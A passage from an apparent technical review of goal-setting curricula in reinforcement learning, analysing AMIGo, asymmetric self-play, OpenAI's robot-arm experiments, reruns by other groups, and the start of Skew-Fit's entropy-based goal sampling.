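Campero and colleagues compared AMIGo with four methods that give the solver a bonus for exploring. A count-based method rewards rarely visited states, RND rewards states that a network predicts badly because they are unfamiliar, ICM rewards outcomes the agent failed to predict, and RIDE rewards actions that change the agent's internal description of the scene. They also ran asymmetric self-play, in which one policy sets goals for another by acting in the environment. The table gives the mean reward on the target task at the end of training, with the standard deviation over five runs.

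| Task | AMIGo | RND | RIDE | Visit counts | ICM | Asymmetric self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key corridor, medium | 0.93 ± 0.00 | 0.89 ± 0.00 | 0.90 ± 0.00 | 0.90 ± 0.00 | 0.42 ± 0.21 | 0 |
| Obstructed maze, medium | 0.92 ± 0.00 | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.04 ± 0.04 | 0.19 ± 0.19 | 0 |
| Obstructed maze, medium-hard | 0.83 ± 0.05 | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 0.86 ± 0.06 | 0 | 0.16 ± 0.32 | 0 |
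| Key corridor, hard | 0.54 ± 0.45 | 0.23 ± 0.40 | 0.19 ± 0.37 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key corridor, harder | 0.44 ± 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstructed maze, hard | 0.17 ± 0.34 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AMIGo matches RND and RIDE on the three easier tasks and does better only on the hard ones, where the standard deviations are about as large as the means or larger. A run on a hard task ends with a reward of about 0.9 if it succeeds and zero if it fails, so the mean of 0.54 on the hard corridor doesn't describe a typical run. Three successes and two failures would give roughly the published figures for that task. AMIGo solved the hardest maze in one run of five. One run at 0.85 and four at zero give exactly the published 0.17 ± 0.34.

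Five runs are too few to say how often AMIGo solves such a task. One success in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 72 per cent. Five runs are also too few to establish that AMIGo beats RIDE on the hard corridor, where AMIGo seems to have succeeded about three times and RIDE about once. If the two methods were equally good and had four successes between them in ten runs, AMIGo would get at least three of them about a quarter of the time. The results do establish that AMIGo can solve the two hardest tasks, on which none of the rivals earned any reward.

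The group's comparisons with most of the other methods were fair. It ran the four bonus methods with every combination of a full view of the grid and a partial view around the agent, and reported the best result for each task. All four scored almost nothing with the full view, which AMIGo used. The weakest comparison is with IMPALA, the learning algorithm underneath AMIGo, run without any bonus. The group took IMPALA's scores of zero on the two easiest tasks from an earlier paper and assumed it would score zero on the rest.

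Asymmetric self-play did learn on two simpler grids, so the code worked. The method's failure here is weak evidence about its value on other kinds of task.

### How the goals changed, and which rewards mattered

The group tracked the proposed goals during one run on the hardest maze. The setter first chose tiles close to the solver. Later it chose tiles in other rooms, so the solver had to open doors, and finally it chose tiles that required the solver to clear obstacles or handle objects. It often proposed these last goals before the solver had received any reward from the target task. The setter's reward fell when the solver learned to reach the current goals quickly, and recovered as the setter found harder ones.

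The results also depended on two rewards the setter receives in addition to the slow-success reward. It shares in the target-task reward, which keeps it from leading the solver away from that task, and it gets a bonus for naming a tile whose object type changes when the next episode begins. The bonus steers it towards the parts of the grid that vary between layouts, including the doors and keys. On the easiest corridor, the full system needed 7 million steps, compared with 240 million when the setter had no share in the target-task reward and 400 million without the bonus. Neither reduced version received any reward on the four harder tasks. This is weak evidence on the hardest maze, where the full system also failed in most runs, but the results on the other three are good evidence that the additions matter.

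The setter received another bonus for proposing kinds of goals it had rarely proposed before. This bonus sped up learning on the hard corridor but slowed it elsewhere.

Campero's group also tried smoother rewards for the setter, but these did worse than the abrupt threshold. One version, in which the reward grew in proportion to the number of steps up to t* and then decayed, failed on all six tasks. The formula suggests that it failed because the setter could get more reward from an easier goal. With a threshold of 20, a goal that the solver always reaches in 15 steps gives the setter 0.75, while a goal that it reaches in exactly 20 steps 70 per cent of the time gives an average of only 0.7. If the setter chooses the easier goal, the solver has no slow successes and the threshold doesn't change. Under the original rule, the same two goals give −0.3 and 0.4. A bell-shaped reward centred on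 the threshold has a similar weakness, because it gives almost the full reward for successes that are slightly too quick. This version solved only the two easiest tasks, and did so slowly.

### Reruns by other groups

In *BeBold*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) ran AMIGo four times on each of several MiniGrid tasks. It scored 0.89 on the medium corridor and zero on the two larger ones. They stopped training after 120 million steps, but Campero's group had needed about 140 million and 300 million on those two, so the zeros are consistent with the original results and show how much training AMIGo needs. In the same experiments, IMPALA without any bonus scored 0.91 on the medium corridor, but the AMIGo paper lists its score there as zero.

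BeBold has no setter. It gives the agent a bonus for stepping from a familiar state to an unfamiliar one:

max(1/N(s′) − 1/N(s), 0),

where N(s) is the number of visits to the old state and N(s′) the number to the new one. The agent can collect this only on its first visit to a state in each episode. BeBold scored 0.93 and 0.94 on the two corridors where AMIGo got nothing. Zhang and colleagues also object that a curriculum such as AMIGo's goes on paying the solver for practice goals for as long as training lasts, so the final policy doesn't simply maximise the target-task reward. Their own bonus shrinks towards zero as states become familiar.

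Mu and colleagues later ran AMIGo and NovelD, a newer version of BeBold, on the same six tasks as Campero's group. They ran each method five times and reported the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs.

| Task | AMIGo, original mean | AMIGo, rerun | NovelD, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key corridor, medium | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Key corridor, hard | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
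| Key corridor, harder | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Obstructed maze, medium | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Obstructed maze, medium-hard | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Obstructed maze, hard | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.91 |

In this rerun, AMIGo did much better than NovelD on the larger corridors, the reverse of what Zhang's group had found, but much worse on the hardest maze. AMIGo's score on the medium maze fell from 0.92 to 0.18. The ranking of these methods evidently depends on implementation details as well as on the idea behind each method, so a single table of results is weak evidence for any of them.

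In the rerun, the solver saw only the 7 by 7 tiles in front of it, while the setter still saw the whole grid. Campero's group had listed the need for both to see the whole grid as a limitation of their experiments. A solver can evidently manage with a partial view, at least in the corridors.

AMIGo also needs a map, because the setter names absolute coordinates, and a success test that engineers wrote by hand. The test accepts any change to the tile. This is safe in a puzzle where only the solver moves things, but in a busier world a tile could change by itself and the solver would earn a reward for a change it didn't cause. Colas and colleagues list learning to represent goals and learning to measure one's own progress among the challenges for agents that set their own goals. AMIGo does neither, and learns only which of the available tiles to name.

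### Goals stated in language

Coordinates describe many useful goals poorly. In MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack, one task requires the agent to find a magic wand, pick it up and fire it at a minotaur, and no tile on the map corresponds to firing a wand. Mu's group therefore built L-AMIGo, whose setter picks a short description such as "open the red door". The solver succeeds when it reaches a state with exactly that description. A program built into the environment supplies the descriptions, and the setter chooses among those the solver has already come across.

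The setter might propose a goal involving a red door when the grid has none, so it combines a policy network with a grounding network. The policy network scores each description by the same slow-success reward as in AMIGo, and the grounding network estimates whether the description is achievable from the starting state. The setter picks a goal with probability proportional to the product of these two values. The grounding network is trained to predict the first description the solver will meet in an episode. Without the grounding network, L-AMIGo did equally well on MiniHack, where the available goals vary little, but was less stable on MiniGrid, where the door colours change each time.

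Across 13 tasks, six from MiniGrid and seven from MiniHack, the interquartile mean rose from 0.57 with AMIGo to 0.84 with L-AMIGo. On the hard version of the wand task it rose from zero to 0.85, though with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.90. In one of the corridor tasks, the setter first proposed "open the door", then opening doors of particular colours, then picking up the key, and finally picking up the ball, which is the target task. On the wand task it also proposed useless goals, such as throwing stones at the minotaur.

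Part of this gain comes from information that AMIGo lacked. When Mu's group added the descriptions to the MiniGrid solvers' input, AMIGo's score on MiniGrid rose from 0.62 to 0.88, compared with 0.90 for L-AMIGo. L-AMIGo still learned faster or more steadily on several tasks.

The group also tested whether the wording matters by replacing each description with an arbitrary number, which removed the resemblance between goals such as going to a red door and going to a yellow one. L-AMIGo's score fell by 0.20, which is most of its 0.27 lead over AMIGo. The researchers nevertheless conclude that language helps mainly by grouping many states under one description. That conclusion fits L-AMIGo less well than it fits the language version of NovelD, which did about as well with numbers as with words.

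Rewarding the solver for every description it met, without a setter to choose among them, failed completely. The solver kept going to the nearest wall or door. The method therefore needs some measure of difficulty or novelty, but perhaps not a steadily rising threshold. On MiniHack the group started the threshold, t*, at 1 and capped it at 2, so almost any success counted as slow. The goals there probably progressed because the list of descriptions grew and the setter shared in the target-task reward.

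L-AMIGo still depends on a program that describes states accurately. It also treats "go to the door" and "approach the door" as different goals, which would make it unworkable in the full game of NetHack, where the number of possible messages is unlimited.

### A language model in place of the trained setter

*Words as Beacons* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and colleagues, 2024) removed the setter's training. A large language model receives the starting grid and an explanation of what keys, doors and balls do, then lists subgoals in order. The solver gets a small reward for reaching each subgoal, and the reward is larger if it gets there quickly. This setter has no reward of its own and doesn't adjust to the solver's progress. The group reports that solvers learned in as little as 1/200 of the training steps that AMIGo and L-AMIGo needed.

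Much of that speed comes from knowledge that AMIGo's setter had to acquire by trial and error. The solvers also trained mostly without the language model, because querying it in every episode would have been impractical. Instead, the researchers measured its error rate on 1,000 grids per task, then gave the solvers subgoals from an expert source with errors inserted at the same rate. Llama 3, the most accurate of the three models overall, placed 97 per cent of subgoals correctly in the medium corridor. In a maze with a blocked door, it placed 45 per cent correctly and never produced a fully correct list.

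In the largest corridor, though, the least accurate model, DeepSeek, led to the fastest learning. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that its mistakes sometimes placed a subgoal closer to the solver than the correct one, so the solver earned rewards sooner. They also tested the subgoals and their rewards separately. A solver that saw the subgoals but earned nothing for reaching them failed on the tasks with the longest wait for a reward. Giving the solver the subgoal rewards without showing it the subgoals worked about as well as giving it both, and the solver could then work without the language model after training.

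## Setting a goal by carrying it out: asymmetric self-play

Goal GAN, the setter-solver system and AMIGo all propose goals without having to reach them, so each needs some way to discourage unreachable goals. In asymmetric self-play, the setter reaches the goal first. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method as a game between two policies, a setter called Alice and a solver called Bob, that take turns controlling the same body.

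Alice begins in a starting state and acts until she chooses a stop action, which hands control to Bob. In the reverse version of the game, Bob continues from where Alice stopped and must return the environment to its starting state. In the repeat version, the environment resets and Bob must reach the state in which Alice stopped, by any route. If the agent sees only part of its surroundings, Bob needs to match only the observation of the target state.

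In the repeat version, Alice's actions show that the goal is reachable from the starting state, provided that the same actions always have the same effects. In the reverse version, the goal is reachable only if Bob can undo what Alice did. If Alice knocks a cup off a table and it breaks, Bob can't restore it. The game therefore needs an environment that resets or has at least nearly reversible actions. It doesn't need a goal space that a program can divide into regions, as SAGG-RIAC does, or a network that outputs goals, as Goal GAN does. Designers still have to write the success test that compares Bob's state with the goal.

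### Why the easiest failure pays best

Let t_A be the number of steps Alice takes before stopping and t_B the number Bob takes to reach the goal. Their rewards are

R_B = −γ t_B

R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A),

where γ is a constant that brings these rewards to the same scale as those of the target task. The two turns share a limit of t_max steps. If Bob fails, his time counts as all the steps that Alice left him, t_max − t_A.

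The simplest test of the game was a hallway of 25 positions in a row, with a limit of 30 steps. The table shows what each policy would earn in five cases.

| What happens | Alice's steps | Bob's steps | Alice earns | Bob earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob matches Alice's time | 5 | 5 | 0 | −5γ |
| Bob succeeds slowly | 5 | 9 | 4γ | −9γ |
| Bob fails on a near goal | 5 | 25 | 20γ | −25γ |
| Bob fails on a farther goal | 12 | 18 | 6γ | −18γ |
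| Bob fails on a distant goal | 16 | 14 | 0 | −14γ |

When Bob fails, Alice receives a reward of γ(30 − 2t_A), as long as this is positive. Each extra step she takes reduces the reward by 2γ, because it adds one to her own time and takes one from Bob's. She therefore does best by choosing the nearest goal that Bob can't reach, which is likely to be only just beyond his ability. AMIGo penalizes its setter when the solver fails, whereas Alice gets her largest reward when Bob fails. The penalty on her own time keeps the goals from becoming too hard.

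Both policies start out random, so Alice's first goals are close to the start. In the hallway, Bob's target task was to walk to a randomly chosen position and stop there. Ordinary reinforcement learning on that task was slow because successes were rare at first. Self-play did about as well as a bonus for visiting rarely seen positions, even though the researchers had tuned the size of that bonus. They also tried a version of Alice that moved at random and never learned. This helped Bob briefly and then held him back, because random steps tend to cancel out, so he never had to make a long trip.

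### The equilibrium argument

Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in a simple enough world the game teaches Bob a "fast" policy, one that travels between any two states in the fewest possible steps. Their argument applies at equilibrium, where neither Alice nor Bob could earn more by changing policy alone.

Alice earns nothing at an equilibrium. If she earned something on some goal, Bob would be taking longer than she did, and he could earn more by switching to the fastest route. Now suppose Bob is slower than necessary between some pair of states. At an equilibrium, Alice never sets him that trip, because he could then earn more by speeding up. But if she never sets it, she could earn more by setting it and taking the fastest route herself, which contradicts the equilibrium. Bob must therefore take a fastest route between every pair of states.

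The argument assumes a finite number of states, with each next state determined entirely by the current state and action. Bob's policy must be a table with a separate entry for every combination of current state and goal, so that improving one entry never makes another worse. Starting states must cover the whole state space, and the environment must either reset or be perfectly reversible.

The argument also leaves out the time limit. Under the reward formula, Alice earns nothing for a goal that takes her half the limit or more, even if Bob could never reach it. In the hallway, where the longest possible trip is 24 steps, she earns nothing for any trip of 15 steps or more. She would have a reason to set the 24-step trip only if the limit were longer than 48 steps.

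Even where the argument holds, it doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium. Sukhbaatar and colleagues explain that it may not, because gradient methods improve a policy through small changes. If Alice has practically no chance of setting a certain goal, she never learns that it would earn her reward, and Bob becomes fast only on the goals she does set. Her reward also doesn't favour variety, because it is averaged over episodes. She earns as much by repeating one goal that Bob always fails as by rotating through a hundred of them. If the policies are neural networks instead of tables, Bob isn't guaranteed to be fast even on the goals that Alice sets.

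This happened with a simulated swimming worm. A plot of where Alice handed over control showed that she favoured one direction, and Bob mostly learned to swim that way. Ideally, she would have taught him to swim from anywhere to anywhere. The researchers suggested training several Alices to behave differently from one another.

In the reverse version, Alice can also lose her incentive to look for new challenges. If one takes much longer to undo than to do, she can keep earning reward from it however well Bob performs.

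### Practice for a target task

These experiments used the game to supplement training on a target task. Bob alternated between playing against Alice and attempting the task alone for an ordinary reward. Sukhbaatar and colleagues ran each setting ten times and measured how much practice on the target task Bob needed.

The first of the larger tests used MazeBase, a set of grid puzzles. A wall with a door divides the grid, and the agent must reach a flag on the far side. At the start the door is closed and the light is off, so the agent can see only the light switch. It has to turn on the light and then use a key switch to open the door. The self-play episodes had no flag. With the repeat version, Bob learned the task much sooner than an agent that practised only the task.

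In one run, Alice at first touched none of the three objects. She then set goals that involved one of them, later two, and finally all three, and she took longer and longer before stopping. An Alice who acted at random never used more than one object.

In Mountain Car, a car in a valley must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out, and the only reward comes at the top. Rolling down is far easier than climbing, so the researchers used only the repeat version. Bob did about as well as agents trained with VIME and SimHash, two methods that reward agents for exploring. Ordinary policy-gradient training never solved the task.

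In the target task, SwimmerGather, the worm gained a point for each green apple it reached and lost a point for each red bomb it hit. Neither was present during self-play, so Bob practised only swimming. He began to earn reward earlier than agents trained with VIME or SimHash, and ended at about the same level as SimHash. Without self-play, the same basic learning algorithm failed completely. Self-play helped even though Alice preferred one direction, so a narrow curriculum can still be useful when the target task mainly requires the agent to move at all.

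The last test used the opening of a game of StarCraft with no enemies. The agent had 200 steps, a little over three minutes of play, to mine minerals, build a barracks and train as many marines as possible. Matching Alice's whole game state would have been nearly impossible, so Bob succeeded if he had at least as many units of each type and at least as many minerals as Alice. Self-play made learning much faster, and the final reward was higher than with a bonus for rarely seen states.

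These comparisons don't count self-play steps, because self-play uses no reward from the target task. That is reasonable if a person has to judge each attempt at the task, but misleading if the main constraint is running the robot or the simulator. In one version of the worm experiment, self-play took up 75 per cent of the steps in every batch, and the learning curves leave those steps out.

The benefit also depends on whether the practice resembles the target task. Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested this in the MazeBase puzzle by varying the share of self-play episodes that began with the light off from 10 to 90 per cent. In the target task, Bob always has to turn the light on. The table shows what he tends to practise in each case.

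| Version | Light usually on at the start | Light usually off at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | Alice turns it off and Bob turns it back on | Alice turns it on and Bob turns it back off |
| Repeat | Alice turns it off and Bob does the same | Alice turns it on and Bob does the same |

Self-play greatly reduced the training needed when Bob practised turning the light on, but helped less when he practised turning it off. With the light off in 30 per cent of episodes, the reverse version worked well and the repeat version did poorly. Alice's reward was the same throughout and doesn't depend on the target task, so the game can't by itself correct a mismatch between what Bob practises and what the target task requires.

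### A second version with turns of fixed length

Sukhbaatar, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Goal Embeddings via Self-Play for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, simplified the rewards. Bob gets 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and Alice gets 1 minus Bob's reward. The time she takes no longer reduces her reward, but she has a fixed number of steps, which limits how hard her goals can be. With a four-legged robot similar to the Ant, she had exactly 50 steps and Bob had up to 70, so he could make a few mistakes and still succeed.

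Short turns keep both policies close to the starting point. The group therefore let an episode continue for up to four games as long as Bob kept succeeding, with each game starting where the previous one ended.

Two other changes address weaknesses of the first version. Alice has already reached the goal, so her actions show one way to reach it, and Bob trains partly by imitating them. Alice also receives a bonus for keeping her actions unpredictable, called an entropy bonus. By the end of training on the four-legged robot, her goals lay in every direction, and the group reports that a large entropy bonus was important for this.

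After self-play, a third policy called Charlie learned the target task by giving Bob a new goal every 50 steps. In AntGather, the robot has to collect green objects and avoid red ones, and if it jumps too high, it loses 10 points and the episode ends. Charlie and Bob got an average reward of 0.5 over five runs. The original form of self-play and two standard algorithms, REINFORCE and PPO, never got a positive reward. The experiment added Charlie and changed the rewards, the length of the turns and the imitation all at once, so it doesn't show which change was responsible. The group credits Charlie for much of the improvement on a simpler task with a key and a door.

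Bob was also useful well outside the area where he had practised. During self-play he travelled at most 0.7 units from the start, but when the researchers later held a single goal signal fixed, he travelled 6 units or more in the corresponding direction.

### OpenAI's robot arm

In *Asymmetric Self-Play for Automatic Goal Discovery in Robotic Manipulation*, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) wanted one policy that could arrange objects on a table in any way a person might request. They trained Bob in simulation, only on Alice's goals, and then tested Bob on tasks that people had designed, without any further training. Researchers call success without such training zero-shot generalization.

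Each episode starts with objects in random positions and contains up to five goals. Alice and Bob work in separate copies of the scene.

1. Alice moves the arm for a fixed number of steps, 100 in the experiments with blocks. The final arrangement of the objects becomes the goal.
2. Bob tries to produce the same arrangement. Every object must end up within 4 centimetres and 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, of its place in the goal.
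3. If Bob succeeds, Alice sets another goal. If he fails, his remaining turns count as failures, but Alice goes on setting goals.

Bob earns 1 point for each object he puts in place, loses the point if he moves the object away again, and earns 5 more when all the objects are in place. Alice earns 5 points for each goal that counts as a failure for Bob, plus smaller rewards and penalties that keep her goals sensible. She therefore gains more when Bob fails early. His failures can earn her 25 points if they start with the first goal, but 5 if he fails only on the last.

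When an episode has several goals, later goals can build on earlier ones. For instance, a tower of two blocks may become a tower of three. Bob's network also has a memory, so he can learn how the objects in the episode behave and use what he learned on the next goal.

Alice's reward doesn't depend on time. Plappert and colleagues tried the original time-based reward in their system and found very similar performance. The fixed 100-step length of Alice's turn probably partly replaces the original game's time penalty, since she can't set a goal that takes her longer than that.

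### Imitating Alice

Bob's reward is very sparse. The arm has six controls with 11 settings each, which gives about 1.8 million possible actions at every step. An untrained policy therefore has little chance of picking up a block by accident. When Bob fails, the system applies hindsight relabelling to Alice's attempt instead of his own. It labels the record of her turn with her final state as the goal, then trains Bob to be more likely to take the actions she took.

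The method uses only goals that Bob failed to reach. Alice doesn't have a goal while she acts, and may have reached her final state by accident or by a roundabout route. If Bob has already succeeded, learning from her example could replace a good solution with a worse one.

Bob minimizes the sum of an ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and 0.5 times this imitation loss:

L = −E[ clip( π_B(a | s, g) / π_old(a | s, g), 0.8, 1.2 ) ].

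Here a is an action that Alice took in state s, g is her final state, π_B is Bob's policy in training and π_old is his policy when the system collected the example. The loss falls as Bob becomes more likely to take Alice's action. The clip function keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, so once the action is 20 per cent more likely than before, further increases don't lower the loss. Without this limit, imitation sometimes changed the policy too abruptly.

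*Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) likewise points out that Alice's trajectory gives Bob an example to learn from even when he fails. The goal setters in Goal GAN and AMIGo can't supply one.

Plappert and colleagues removed or changed parts of the system one at a time. Without imitation, Bob failed completely on every test task. Removing the clip made learning slightly slower and less steady. Imitating Alice on all goals, instead of only those Bob had failed, made learning unstable on the block-flipping task. With one goal per episode instead of five, Bob learned much more slowly.

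### What Bob could do without further training

The first tests used one or two blocks. Bob had to push them to given positions, turn them to given orientations, hold one in the air, or stack them. Bob learned all four tasks while practising only Alice's goals.

For comparison, the team trained policies directly on a mixture of the four test tasks, using several hand-designed curricula. An automatic rule made each curriculum harder as the policy improved.

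| Training | What the policy learned |
|---|---|
| Test tasks, no curriculum | Nothing |
| Goals that start close by and move away, with rotation counting more and more | To push and flip a single block |
| A growing share of goals in the air and stacks | Nothing |
| All of these curricula together | Not to pick up or stack blocks |
| Self-play, without the test tasks | All four tasks |

The team reports spending a good deal of time improving the hand-made curricula. The policies trained on them also had the advantage of practising the test tasks. But without Alice they had no solutions to imitate, and Bob learned nothing without imitation either. The comparison is strong evidence for goals that come with solutions. It doesn't show that Alice chooses better goals than a hand-made curriculum does, because the team didn't test a hand-made curriculum with demonstrations.

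Alice also found goals that the designers hadn't thought of, such as lifting several blocks at once, or building a tower and propping it up with a joint of the arm. Bob eventually learned to do these things by imitation.

The team then used up to ten objects of varied shapes and sizes, and gave the policies camera images. Each policy trained on 256 graphics processors, up from one in the block experiments, and the simulations ran on 16,704 processors, up from 1,856. The test tasks used objects that Bob had never encountered. Bob had to set a table with a plate and cutlery, put chess pieces beside a board, stand dominoes in a curve and assemble a tangram, a puzzle of seven flat pieces.

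Plappert and colleagues tested Bob 100 times on each task and describe the results as decent for many of them. Two tasks that remained hard were ball capture, where trapping two balls between cylinders takes careful handling because the balls roll, and building a rainbow from nested arches, which involves concave shapes. Bob also had trouble with towers of more than three blocks. He had partly learned that the order of the blocks matters, but couldn't apply this to towers of arbitrary height.

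All of this took place in simulation. Bob must start from the same arrangement as Alice, which is easy to restore in a simulator and difficult on a real table. The team proposed training both policies in simulation and then adapting Bob's to a physical robot.

### Is the game unstable?

Several of the game's best-known critics also helped develop Goal GAN. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to reach one fixed goal from anywhere in a maze. They had Alice start at the goal and move away, and Bob then had to find his way back. Bob learned faster than an agent that started from random places, but he stopped improving while still failing from more than 40 per cent of the maze.

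The group traced this to two problems. First, Alice's movements were drawn from a single bell curve, which can favour only one direction at a time, so all her proposals gathered in one place. Second, when Bob improved faster than Alice, he could return from anywhere she went in less time than she had taken to get there. This made t_B less than t_A, so her reward was zero and small changes in her behaviour didn't alter it, which left her with no signal to learn from.

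To demonstrate the second problem, the researchers replaced Bob with a program that could return from anywhere within a set distance of the goal. After ten rounds of training, Alice had settled on a spot just outside this circle, which is the best place for her. They then enlarged the circle to cover her spot. Her reward dropped to zero, but she stayed where she was. Resetting Alice or making her movements more random might fix this toy problem. The researchers argue that neither fix would work against a real Bob, because Alice would need a policy about as complex as his to find something he couldn't do.

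Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied in a footnote that the analysis depends on a sudden jump in Bob's ability relative to Alice's, and that such a jump is unlikely in practice. This is a fair objection to the demonstration, in which the researchers enlarged the circle by hand, but not to the maze experiment, where Bob was an ordinary learning policy and Alice still got stuck. The footnote also doesn't address the first problem. The swimming worm had shown a similar preference for one direction even though its controls, unlike those in the maze, were discrete.

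OpenAI's version kept working, however, so the game is not inherently unstable. Plappert and colleagues matched Alices and Bobs from different stages of training against each other. Later Bobs did better against any given Alice. With two blocks, later Alices also set goals on which Bobs failed more often, so Alice had not run out of goals that earned her a reward.

Several features of that system probably helped. Objects start in random positions, so even an Alice who always makes similar movements produces different goals. Her controls have discrete settings, so her policy can give high probability to several quite different movements at once, and she receives a small entropy bonus. In a fifth of the games, one of the two policies plays against an older version of the other, which the team introduced to improve stability and prevent forgetting.

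The simpler reward is a less likely explanation. Like the original one, it gives Alice nothing if Bob masters everything she proposes, and the two rewards performed alike in OpenAI's test. Imitation helps Bob when he falls behind, as on the robot arm, where he learned nothing without it. In the maze, Bob got ahead of Alice and she had nothing to learn from, a problem that imitation doesn't address.

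### Why other groups' tests found it weak

Asymmetric self-play did poorly as a baseline in the Goal GAN and AMIGo experiments. It did beat uniformly random goals in Goal GAN's Ant experiments, but the learning curves there didn't count Alice's steps. Both comparisons used the original game, without imitation.

Du, Abbeel and Grover (2022), in *It Takes Four to Tango*, also found OpenAI's version weak even with imitation, so imitation can't be the whole explanation. They used five simulated tasks, including walking, tossing a ball and steering a point around walls, with three runs of each method. The test goals lay outside the region where the other methods were allowed to set practice goals. Du and colleagues attribute the poor result to Alice's limited exploration. She can only set goals she has learned to reach, so early in training Bob spends many episodes on simple, similar goals.

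This weakness matters less with more computing power. OpenAI had enough to train past a slow start, while other groups compared methods over much shorter training runs. The baselines also differed. OpenAI compared the game only with curricula that people had designed, and didn't run Goal GAN or any other learned goal-setter on the robot arm. Du's group included a baseline that drew goals at random from the permitted region, which did well on several tasks because it covered the region evenly from the beginning.

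The kind of goal probably matters as well. If a robot has to reach points on a floor, a program can pick a reasonable goal instantly, while Alice is slower because she must first learn to walk there. But a program that places objects on a table at random almost never produces a block held in the air or a balanced tower. For goals like these, acting in the simulator is a good way to find out which arrangements are possible, and it also yields a solution. No experiment has varied the computing power, the rivals and the kind of goal separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

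Du and colleagues' own method, CuSP, divides Alice's work among more players. It has two solvers and two setters, and the setters are networks that propose goals without acting. One setter's reward is the first solver's return minus the second's on the same goal, and the other setter's reward is the reverse. A setter therefore gains only from goals that its own solver handles better than the other does, and neither setter gains if the solvers get equal returns because a goal is impossible or easy for both.

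CuSP matched or beat the other methods on most of the tasks. It also performed better than Goal GAN and random goals when the researchers added a third dimension to the goal space, along which the arm couldn't move. They left asymmetric self-play out of that test because Alice only sets goals that she has already reached, so the extra dimension would not have affected her. Unlike the original game, CuSP needs designers to specify a goal space. Its setters also never carry out their goals, so a solver has no demonstrations to imitate.

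## Spreading goals over everything the agent can reach: Skew-Fit

Goal GAN, AMIGo and asymmetric self-play all choose goals according to how well the solver does on them. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2020) doesn't use the solver's results, and its setter aims only to make the goals as varied as possible. The method is designed for a robot that practises alone and later receives a goal from a person, as a picture of the desired result. The goal isn't known during practice, so the robot should learn to bring about every state it can reach.

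### Varied goals, reliably reached

Entropy is a measure of variety. If goal i comes up with probability p_i, the entropy of the goals is

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i,

in units called nats. Entropy is zero if the same goal comes up every time and highest if all goals are equally likely. With three goals the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats.

Let G be the goal and S the state in which the solver ends its attempt. Skew-Fit's objective is the mutual information between them, which measures how much the final state reveals about the goal:

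I(S; G) = H(G) − H(G | S).

H(G) measures how varied the goals are, and H(G | S) measures the uncertainty about the goal that remains once the solver's final state is known. If there are three equally likely goals and the solver always reaches the one it is given, the final state identifies the goal. H(G | S) is then zero, and the mutual information equals H(G), which is 1.10 nats. If the solver stops in the same place whatever the goal, the mutual information is zero. It is also zero if the setter always proposes the same goal, even if the solver always reaches it. The objective therefore requires both diverse goals and a solver that reaches them reliably.

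The same quantity equals H(S) − H(S | G), which is high when the solver visits many states and the goal determines which one. Exploration bonuses such as BeBold's encourage only visiting many states. Pong and colleagues object that a policy trained on such bonuses moves on to newer states, forgets the old ones, and gives a user no way to send it to a chosen state. In their survey, Colas and colleagues similarly distinguish agents that seek new experiences from agents that learn to master their own goals, and they put Skew-Fit in the second group.

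The setter is meant to raise H(G) and the solver to lower H(G | S). The solver's reward is log q(G | S), where q is a model that predicts the goal from the final state. If q is a Gaussian centred on that state, the reward is the negative squared distance to the goal, up to constants. Skew-Fit's solver therefore gets a higher reward for ending closer to the goal, so its reward isn't sparse.

### Why the setter must learn which images are possible

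A program can draw goals uniformly from an open floor of known size, but it can't do this when the goals are camera images. The images in these experiments measure 48 by 48 pixels, and choosing values for all 2,304 pixels at random produces what looks like static. The pictures that the robot's camera could take are a tiny fraction of all possible images, and nobody can list them in advance.

The pictures in the robot's memory show possible situations, but the sample is lopsided. A robot that moves at random in front of a door mostly sees a closed door. RIG, an earlier method by Nair and colleagues, trains a generator on these pictures and uses its output as goals. The generator then produces mostly pictures of closed doors, so the solver practises leaving the door closed and adds more of the same pictures to the memory.

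Both RIG and Skew-Fit use a variational autoencoder as the generator. One of its two networks compresses an image into a short code of 4 to 16 numbers, and the other rebuilds the image from the code. The solver's reward is minus the distance between the codes of the current image and the goal image.

Skew-Fit breaks the cycle by giving rare pictures more weight:

1. The solver pursues goals from the current generator, and the system stores the states it visits.
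2. The system estimates the density q(s) of each stored state, meaning how likely the generator is to produce it, and gives the state the weight q(s)^α, where α is negative.
3. It draws a new sample of stored states in proportion to these weights and trains the generator to imitate that sample.
4. The process repeats with the new generator.

The setter's reward is therefore the probability that it gives to the reweighted states.

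Suppose the solver has spent 80 per cent of its visits in one state, 15 per cent in a second and 5 per cent in a third, and the density estimates are exact. With α = −0.5, the weights are 1/√0.80, 1/√0.15 and 1/√0.05, or 1.12, 2.58 and 4.47. Multiplying each weight by its state's share of visits and rescaling to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. The table shows the effect of other values of α.

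| α | First state | Second state | Third state | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reweighting) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| −0.5 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| −2.5 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.51 |

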